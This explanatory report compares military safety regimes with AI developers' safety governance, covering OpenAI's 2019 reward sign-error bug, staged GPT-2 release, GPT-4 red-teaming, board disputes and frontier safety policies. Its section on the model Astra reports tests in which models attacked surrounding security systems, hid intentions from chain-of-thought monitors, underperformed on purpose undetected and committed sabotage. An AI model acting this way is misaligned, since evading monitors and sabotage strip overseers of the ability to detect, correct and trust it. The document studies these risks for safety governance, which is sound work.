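Both programmes had independent reviewers, so having one is not enough. In the submarine programme, NAVSEA's safety office takes part in the certification meeting, can stop the process, and sends its own auditors to inspect the equipment. On the Nimrod, QinetiQ was independent of the manufacturer, but it never clarified its role and sent a poorly briefed person to the critical handover meeting. Nobody checked whether QinetiQ had done its job, and the MOD had stopped its full airworthiness audits.

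How each programme treated missing evidence probably mattered more. In SUBSAFE, a missing record prevents certification, and the programme manager has to find the record or have the work redone. The Nimrod team approved a safety case with 40 per cent of its hazards still open, and the aircraft kept flying while the team dealt with those hazards on paper. Somebody would have had to decide to ground the fleet, during two wars. The Thiokol engineers had faced the same difficulty before the Challenger launch, when they had to prove that launching was unsafe.

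SUBSAFE's narrow scope also makes it easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a weld has a test record, but can't establish from a form that a team has thought of every way an old aircraft might catch fire. The narrow scope also limits what SUBSAFE-style checks could have done for the Nimrod. The dangerous duct was part of the design, so perfect records might only have confirmed that workers had installed it correctly. Someone had to ask whether the design itself was safe, which is the purpose of a safety case. After Thresher, the Navy asked this kind of question about its submarines in a full design review, then built many of the answers into its requirements.

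The two organisations also drew different conclusions from past success. Navy reviewers found complacency after two decades without the loss of a certified submarine. The Nimrod's managers assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for three decades. Avoiding that assumption was easier for the Navy, which reminded its staff every year of the accident that had killed 129 people, and whose engineers did not have to reconstruct the reasoning behind a thirty-year-old aircraft.

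One success and one failure, chosen because their outcomes are known, support only limited conclusions. Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults he considered common in military safety cases, including outsourcing, neglect of ageing and the assumption of safety. Most aircraft with such safety cases never caught fire, so few people would have had a reason to reread the documents.

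## OpenAI's training and release decisions before written policies, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards required for models with dangerous abilities, in December 2023. By then it had been training language models for more than five years and had released GPT-4. Its staff had mostly decided case by case whether to hold back a model or ask outsiders to test it, without the kind of signed evidence the US Navy requires before a submarine goes to sea.

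### The sign error of 2019

In 2019 an OpenAI team was training GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a person gives it, to write more cheerfully. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe the method. Labellers working through a contractor, Scale AI, read the opening of a passage and chose the most positive of four continuations. The team trained a reward model to predict their choices, then used reinforcement learning to push GPT-2 towards text that the reward model scored highly. A model trained only to raise that score drifts into gibberish, so the team subtracted a penalty:

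reward = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives to a piece of text, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. The penalty is large if the model in training favours text that the original would almost never have produced, and β sets the penalty's weight.

While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. A mistake like this usually produces incoherent text, probably because reversing the whole formula turns the penalty into a bonus for abandoning normal English. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, which seems to have cancelled that effect. The training now favoured the worst-scoring text that still read like natural language. Some invented numbers show the difference:

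| Continuation | Score r | Penalty | Intended reward | Whole formula reversed | Reward with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Sexually explicit and fluent | −3 | 0.5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 10 | −11 | 11 | −9 |

The model learns to write whatever has the highest reward, which is cheerful text in the intended version, gibberish in the reversed one and explicit text with the bug. The team had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The instruction was sensible, but the reversed sign made explicit text the most rewarding thing to write. The model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The team was asleep and found out only after the training had finished.

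The model could only produce text, so the error did little harm. Ziegler and his co-authors suggested a safeguard modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which factory workers pull to stop the production line when something is wrong. It would have let any labeller stop the training. This would probably have worked if labellers were rating the model's output while it trained, as they did in some of the team's experiments. Software that paused training when scores collapsed might also have worked, without relying on a contractor's freelancers to feel free to interrupt OpenAI's research.

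A cord that lets labellers stop training is less useful when people disagree about what counts as a fault. The researchers agreed with one another on the best of four continuations only about 60 per cent of the time. They also trained a model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. It learned to copy whole sentences, yet labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to those written by people 96 per cent of the time. The researchers suspected that labellers were judging summaries mainly by whether the text was copied, because that was quick to check, and admitted that they had failed to detect the problem. Labellers who preferred the model's summaries would have had no reason to pull a cord.

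### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI was more cautious about releasing GPT-2 than about watching it train. It announced the model in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the rest over nine months, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, recount:

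| Month in 2019 | Size of the model, in parameters | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

Each version was roughly two to three times the size of the one before, and larger versions wrote more coherently. OpenAI hoped to learn from each release before deciding on the next, and to give other researchers and the public time to adapt.

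OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing misuse, but less so by mid-May, and those people seemed to know little about machine learning. The staff found no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. But they could see little of what skilled criminals or governments were doing, and they knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The lack of visible misuse is therefore weak evidence, like the lack of known outbreaks from recombinant DNA.

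Outside partners found more cause for concern. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge fake news stories hand-picked from GPT-2's output. People found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of the time, and those from the two larger versions about 75 per cent of the time, which was statistically similar to the figure for real New York Times articles. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on writing from different extremist ideologies and found that it could produce text consistent with each. To get access, partners had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit papers for safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher.

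OpenAI's best detector identified text from the largest version with about 95 per cent accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most of the posts it flagged would be written by people if machine-written posts were rare. If 10 posts in 1,000 came from the model and the detector were wrong 5 per cent of the time on both kinds of post, it would flag nine or ten of the model's posts and about fifty written by people. Only about one flagged post in six would be the model's.

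People who favoured open release had two good arguments. Rowan Zellers and his colleagues, who built a similar model called GROVER, found that its largest version could detect text from GROVER models with 92 per cent accuracy, and argued that publishing large models would help people defend themselves. OpenAI replied that publishing also enables misuse, and that no defence is impenetrable. Two researchers at Brown University built and published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that they could. This suggested that OpenAI's delay did little to stop similar models from being released, while it left researchers who could not afford to build their own copy without one.

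There was also a case for more caution in February. OpenAI acknowledged that once it had described GPT-2 and released a small version, motivated people could replicate the larger ones, so withholding them could achieve less. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his own copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A phone call had similarly stopped Paul Berg's virus experiment.

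Unlike the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research, OpenAI's delay covered only its own model, and OpenAI could not find out how far most attempts to copy the model had got. Its nine-month delay influenced some other developers, including the GROVER team and Hugging Face, which also delayed or withheld models. Staged release works only while the developer keeps control of the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered hosted access.

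Solaiman and her co-authors wrote that they had found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication, and that the field urgently needed principled ways to do it. At each stage, OpenAI's staff had judged the evidence good enough. They may well have been right, but another team could have looked at the same forums and waited another year, or released everything in May.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-4

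OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During those seven months it gave early versions to more than fifty outside experts, including specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do*, 2023). These testers could see what the model did before OpenAI had finished adding safeguards, whereas members of the public who had tried to get dangerous information out of ChatGPT, an earlier chatbot, had used it only with its safety training in place.

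Outside experts could recognise dangerous answers in their own fields that OpenAI's engineers would often miss. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the tests showed that GPT-4 could help someone try to identify private individuals when combined with outside data. It could also make some steps of a cyberattack cheaper, such as tricking people into giving up information, though it was not vastly better at hacking than earlier models. Without safeguards, it gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities.

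The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2019 sign-error paper, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. It found early versions ineffective at this. But it could not train the model further for the task, as a determined attacker with the weights could, and it did not have the version OpenAI eventually released, which was better in some relevant ways.

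Testers also worried about what would happen when OpenAI connected GPT-4 to other software. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia who had tested the model, told the Financial Times (2023) that it was "frozen", without memory or the ability to learn, but that access to the internet could make it very powerful. OpenAI began offering plug-ins, which connect the model to outside services, within weeks of the release. OpenAI said it had tested the plug-ins before launch, but experts who had tested GPT-4 without them could not say how safe it was with them.

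OpenAI could forecast some of GPT-4's abilities before training ended. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used smaller models, trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power, to accurately predict GPT-4's results on most of a set of short programming problems. Other abilities were harder to predict. On a test called hindsight neglect, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI said that accurate prediction mattered for safety and planned to record more forecasts before future training runs. But in 2022 it could not have used these forecasts to write reliable stop rules for dangerous abilities, because skill at short programming problems is a poor guide to whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

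The technical report gave no details of GPT-4's size, hardware, data or training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons, so outsiders could not tell how much of the secrecy was for safety. The company said it was committed to independent auditing and planned to share more details with selected third parties. Little written guidance existed at the time for testing models like GPT-4. *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*, from the Federation of American Scientists, compares OpenAI's work with a framework from the US standards agency NIST, which was published in January 2023, when most of the seven months had passed.

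### The disputes over the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI had one formal check before 2023. Microsoft, its largest investor, writes that the two companies set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They defined levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in products, and the board used this process for several models, including GPT-4. This safety board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which oversaw the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman.

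Late in 2022, Microsoft tested a new chatbot in its Bing search engine on users in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays an April 2026 investigation in The New Yorker, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. The investigation reported that Microsoft used GPT-4 in the test, against OpenAI's advice and without the safety board's clearance. Microsoft at first denied using any OpenAI model in the test, but in 2024 it acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 without a prior review by the board. *OpenAI #16*, a history of the company by the blogger thezvi, also treats the story as confirmed. This is the best supported of the disputed claims about the safety board.

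Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that the chatbot was already misbehaving during the test in November 2022. Al-Sibai, in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, is more cautious about the evidence but describes the same problems. After Microsoft launched the chatbot more widely in February 2023, it behaved so erratically in long conversations that Microsoft soon limited them to five turns. If Microsoft had brought the test to the safety board, the board could have asked about the Indian complaints before the wider launch.

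The public evidence is weaker for what Altman told OpenAI's directors. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that in the winter of 2022 he told them the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, she found this out by asking for the documentation. Hagey's account also says that Altman did not tell the directors about the test in India. Windows Central says that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations in a report that covered the Indian test. The companies have not published the approval records, which would show how many of the three enhancements the safety board approved.

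A third dispute concerns a later model. In May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, she said Altman had told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. Her testimony is evidence that Altman gave her a false assurance, but it does not establish that the model was released without a review.

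OpenAI's directors had also complained about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner has said that they learned of it from Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that they "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). They objected to not being told, which is a separate matter from whether anyone had reviewed ChatGPT for safety.

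Most of these witnesses had reasons to be critical. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, Murati runs a competing company, and Toner lost her seat after trying to remove Altman. Murati's testimony is harder to dismiss because she also said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that Musk lost, but the case was about OpenAI's change from a non-profit, so the verdict does not show who was right about the safety board.

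### How much depended on who was there

Personal judgement worked best at OpenAI when somebody had time to think and knew there was a decision to make. Both conditions were met in the staged release of GPT-2 and the expert testing of GPT-4. They were not met during the sign error, when the people who would have recognised the problem were asleep, or in the Indian test, which nobody had submitted to the safety board.

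Toner found that approvals were missing because she doubted Altman's word and asked for the paperwork. A less suspicious director might have believed him, as Axel Ullrich at UCSF had believed a telephone message that a plasmid had been approved. If OpenAI had required a signed approval before any feature launched, with a copy to the directors, they would not have had to rely on her suspicion.

OpenAI also lost the judgement of people who left. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the sign-error paper, and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 report, were among those who left to found Anthropic. Their former colleagues could still read what they had written about stop cords and staged releases, but neither paper required OpenAI to use these measures for its next model.

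Some employees who later left OpenAI could not easily speak about what they had seen, because their exit agreements put their shares in the company at risk. Fortune (2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, said he gave up his shares to avoid being bound by one. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Even if nobody lost shares, the threat could have discouraged people from reporting near misses of the kind INPO collected.

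In November 2023 the directors used their strongest power and dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They failed to persuade executives and staff that he should go, and he returned within days. Murati testified that the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The directors had the legal authority to remove the chief executive, but unlike at Peach Bottom, no regulator, insurer or co-owner had read the same evidence and backed them. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, later argued in The Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself.

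## Written safety policies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* dates the company's first Frontier Safety Framework to 17 May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies voluntarily promised to publish such policies. They agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists eight companies with conditions for halting development, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

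The companies treat their policies as drafts to improve with experience. Anthropic had revised its policy eight times by July 2026, and Google DeepMind had revised its own three times by April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's policy dates from April 2025, and the company was still using that version's cybersecurity thresholds almost word for word in August 2026.

### From a threat to a decision

A frontier safety policy starts with a threat, such as a person with basic technical training using a model to make a known biological weapon. The developer works out which ability a model would need for this to happen and makes that ability a threshold. It then tests for the ability, chooses safeguards for a model that has it, and decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

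OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks models' ability to help people make biological or chemical weapons, to hack, and to speed up AI research, and it sets two thresholds for each ability. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

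In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests and decide in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker would look for ways round the refusals, and they give it the best available tools. They can also order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a trial by outside experts. OpenAI treats any single set of results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people may later find better ways to use it.

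The results go into a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report, which is close to a safety case, then lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works and the risk that remains. It has to cover both malicious users and a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions. It might include claims that the model refuses dangerous requests, that monitors would catch anyone who got round the refusals, or that the model has no connection through which it could do damage.

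Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff that can recommend release, more tests or better safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees it, and the board can reverse it. The advisory group has limited power because the company's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can act without it. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". In the US Navy's submarine programme, by contrast, the safety office can stop a certification until somebody resolves its objection.

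### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of hacking ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. This was a sensible way to handle uncertainty, because OpenAI acted when it could not show that Astra was below the threshold, whereas the Thiokol engineers had been expected to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

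By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence, which it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

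The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI published examples from only a few, so its classification relied partly on judgement. If the classification was wrong, it was too cautious.

The evidence about Astra's safeguards was mixed. When tested with attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of success, would still have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including separate models that screen requests and extra restrictions on users it considers risky.

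OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It gave the model extremely hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Astra never attempted this, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did in 56 per cent of tests.

Two days later OpenAI released Astra and published *Safety overview* (2026), which reported a less reassuring result about one of its safeguards, monitoring a model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before it acts). Astra had more control over this text than its predecessor and was less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which staff had instructed the model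 to hide, and that overall Astra broke security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even so, this finding weakens both the alignment tests and the monitor, because a misaligned model that could hide its intentions might pass the tests and then avoid the monitor. Criticality engineers would not count the two safeguards as independent. OpenAI partly acknowledged the problem and said it needed ways to check a model's alignment that do not rely on its written reasoning.

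OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and planned to give more defenders access later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The release came less than four weeks after the first warning.

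OpenAI's August and September posts do not mention the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, the executive who accepted it or any review by the board. Outsiders can therefore compare the outcome with the thresholds, but they cannot tell from the posts whether the company followed each step. Helen Toner had a similar problem with the approvals of the earlier Deployment Safety Board.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI kept its strictest promise. In version 2 of its framework, it promised to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and later posts, OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks in August 2026, then continued smaller-scale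 work under tighter controls.

Version 2 gives examples of adequate safeguards only for High models. On 1 September, OpenAI described what safeguards for a Critical model must achieve, in the same post in which it announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough. A strict reader would expect a published standard before work resumed. OpenAI can reply that it had not yet classified Astra as Critical, and that the controls it built during the pause were the specification.

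### Who decides at each company

The three companies' policies differ most in how clearly they assign responsibility. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves it to "the appropriate governance function" without specifying who that is.

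| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed governance function |
| Who can stop work | The same leaders, and the board can reverse their decision | The same two people; the board and a trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on what rivals are doing | The governance function, before release and before some high-risk internal uses |
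| What the company promises | Adequate safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Public risk reports every three to six months, and delays in a few situations | Adequate safeguards before release, with recommended levels of security |

The trust in the table is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors. The trust can require an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. Otherwise, Anthropic has to arrange a full review only if a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that outside researchers would need. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures. OpenAI uses outside testers when it thinks a model warrants outside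 testing and testers are available.

Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's gives an engineer on the night shift the authority to stop a training run, whereas even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier could stop flight operations. Both policies let staff report possible violations. Anthropic also promises not to use exit agreements to prevent people from raising safety concerns, a worry raised about OpenAI's agreements in 2024. Reporting can help once somebody has noticed a problem, but an AI agent may have finished an attack before the report reaches an executive.

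Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, and sets "alert thresholds" below them so that staff have time to respond. If a model reaches a critical level, the company writes a safety case before releasing it. In April 2026, it also introduced Tracked Capability Levels for smaller but still significant risks (Google DeepMind, 2025, in a later addition to the post). One of these levels covers models that might get around basic oversight.

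Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against misuse only for external releases. For staff, it relies on background checks and restricted access. Those measures may be adequate against an employee who wants to build a weapon, but they help less if a model with strong hacking skills does something unexpected during training. The company does assess some high-risk internal uses when a model might be able to undermine human control. It also says it applies safeguards throughout a model's life, but it does not make them a condition of further development, as OpenAI does for models that reach its Critical capability threshold.

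All three policies let the company take its competitors into account. Google DeepMind may accept weaker protection for a model if similar models already have few safeguards, because releasing another adds little risk. OpenAI can lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These clauses make sense for each company separately, but if every company uses them, the least careful one can lower the standard for everyone.

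None of the promises has the force of SUBSAFE, in which only the technical authorities can approve exceptions. The companies can revise their policies with the approval of their own leaders or boards. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to match its practices to new laws, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

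### How well the companies have followed their own rules

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and reported four lapses, which are still listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The lapses included finishing one round of tests three days late. Anthropic also changed the tasks it used to measure how well models could work alone, although an ambiguous passage in the policy could be read as requiring it to change the policy first. Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it write out its reasoning or keeping the best of several attempts.

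The fourth lapse was that, in one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin its original policy required, because it had no technique that could predict the margin with confidence. The margin was based on effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. The tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase away from being dangerous. If the danger began at 60 units, the warning should come at 10. A model that narrowly passed just below 10 would be tested again after a fourfold increase, at about 40, and caught before it became dangerous.

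To its credit, Anthropic published all four lapses, which it said posed minimal risk. It also changed the policy in three of the four cases. It extended the time between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It dropped the requirement for a sixfold margin after learning that it did not know how to measure the margin, whereas NIH relaxed its rules for recombinant DNA mainly after biologists had learned more about the organisms.

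Outsiders can check compliance only if companies publish their evidence in time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published the document describing its safety tests weeks later. OpenAI published its detailed system card for Astra on the day of release, which was better for users but gave outside researchers no time to examine the evidence beforehand.

Most of what the public knows about compliance comes from the companies. Anthropic's annual outside review should help, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. Before the Ladbroke Grove crash, British railway auditors made similar checks and missed the faults in the safety cases themselves.

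### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic built its first policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the containment levels for biology laboratories, each with its own list of controls. ASL-2 was for models that had not reached a dangerous threshold. For ASL-3, Anthropic planned stronger protection against theft of the weights and several layers of defence against misuse. Users would pass through access controls, and separate models would screen their requests and the answers in real time. Slower checks would look for patterns of misuse, and staff would respond quickly to new ways round the defences.

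Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

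Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February 2026, ended that unconditional commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe, but no longer promises to stop if it cannot make that argument itself.

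Anthropic's main reason is that a pause by one company might not make the world safer. If Anthropic stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose some of its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The company also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. It now uses ASLs only to describe the protections on its existing models.

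Whether a pause by Anthropic would reduce the risk of catastrophe depends on how its competitors respond. If Anthropic's next model had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rivals' models together had a 4 per cent chance, a pause would cut the total from about 5 per cent to 4, provided the rivals' risk stayed the same. The pause would make the world more dangerous only if it raised the rivals' risk by more than one percentage point, for example because nobody invented a safeguard that they would have copied. This could happen, but a company that earns money by continuing has an obvious reason to overestimate the chance.

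Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

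That is a fair account of the old policy's limits, but it also supports the critics' case. A pledge to pause is most useful when pausing is hardest for the company, and it is of little use if the company can withdraw it as that point approaches. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others raced ahead with weak protections, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge on the basis of a forecast. Giving it up may also have made that situation more likely, because other developers now have less reason to expect Anthropic to pause.

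Anthropic kept some commitments to delay. If it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will delay until it matches them. But neither commitment covers a close race in which some leading companies lack strong safeguards, which is when a stop rule would be most needed. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still choose to pause in other situations, and in the current version of its policy it says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

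The new policy relies more on disclosure and requires more information than the earlier one. In its risk reports, Anthropic has to say how much danger remains after its safeguards and why the benefits of its models justify that danger. If it argues that its models add little to the risk that rivals already create, it must describe those rivals and say what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the trust have to approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument. But Anthropic's executives can now admit that the risk is high and explain why they are continuing, whereas a working stop rule would require the company to stop unless it could meet the standard.

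### Whether the companies look for hazards systematically

A threshold can help only if the developer has thought of the danger it is meant to detect. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius objects that frontier developers do not describe a structured method for finding hazards. He suggests Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which came out of Leveson's work on engineering safety.

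Engineers who use STPA first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including people and managers, and what information each controller receives. For every instruction in the diagram, they ask how it could lead to harm. The command to pause a training run shows how this works:

| How the command could fail | An invented example |
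|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The monitor looks for suspicious reasoning, but the model does not write any |
| Somebody gives it when it causes harm | The pause also stops a program that is cancelling stolen passwords |
| It comes at the wrong time | The agent has already sent data outside the company |
| It ends too early | A tired engineer restarts the run before anyone has found the cause |

These failures depend on how the model, the monitors and the staff work together, and a test of the model's hacking skill would not reveal them. They can all occur without the model crossing a new capability threshold.

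Google DeepMind describes a process that draws on research, expert knowledge and the abilities of its models to identify risks. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the harm could plausibly happen, can be measured, would be severe, was not already possible without frontier AI, and would have effects that are immediate or impossible to repair.

These tests help OpenAI concentrate on serious threats, but requiring dangers to be measurable excludes some of them. OpenAI put a model's abilities to act alone for long periods and to undermine safeguards in a lower "research" category, partly because these were harder to measure or mattered mainly by making other risks worse. OpenAI still requires a report on misalignment when a model reaches High or Critical in a tracked category. A hazard analysis would start with the harm, so it could include these abilities before anyone had a good test for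 them.

STPA also has limits. Engineers can diagram the staff, software and network around a model, but nobody can yet diagram how the model will decide what to do. Managers also cannot tell from a long list of possible failures which ones to deal with first. The team responsible for the Nimrod's safety case identified the hazard that probably destroyed XV230 but did not assess it properly. With a better method, the company would probably have found more ways for AI agents to cause harm, but somebody would also have needed the authority to stop the work until the company dealt with them.

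### Whether the thresholds imply too much confidence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that surpasses people, made a more fundamental criticism of the policies in 2025. It argued that the thresholds imply more confidence than the developers can justify. To rely on a threshold, a company has to know which abilities are dangerous, detect them in time and have safeguards that work. An error in any of these could make a model look safe when it is not.

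The companies' own documents offer considerable support for this. Anthropic could not measure its sixfold margin. In February 2026 it reported that it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It revised its definition of that threshold in April and again in July, and admitted that the threshold was hard to define in a testable way. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis.

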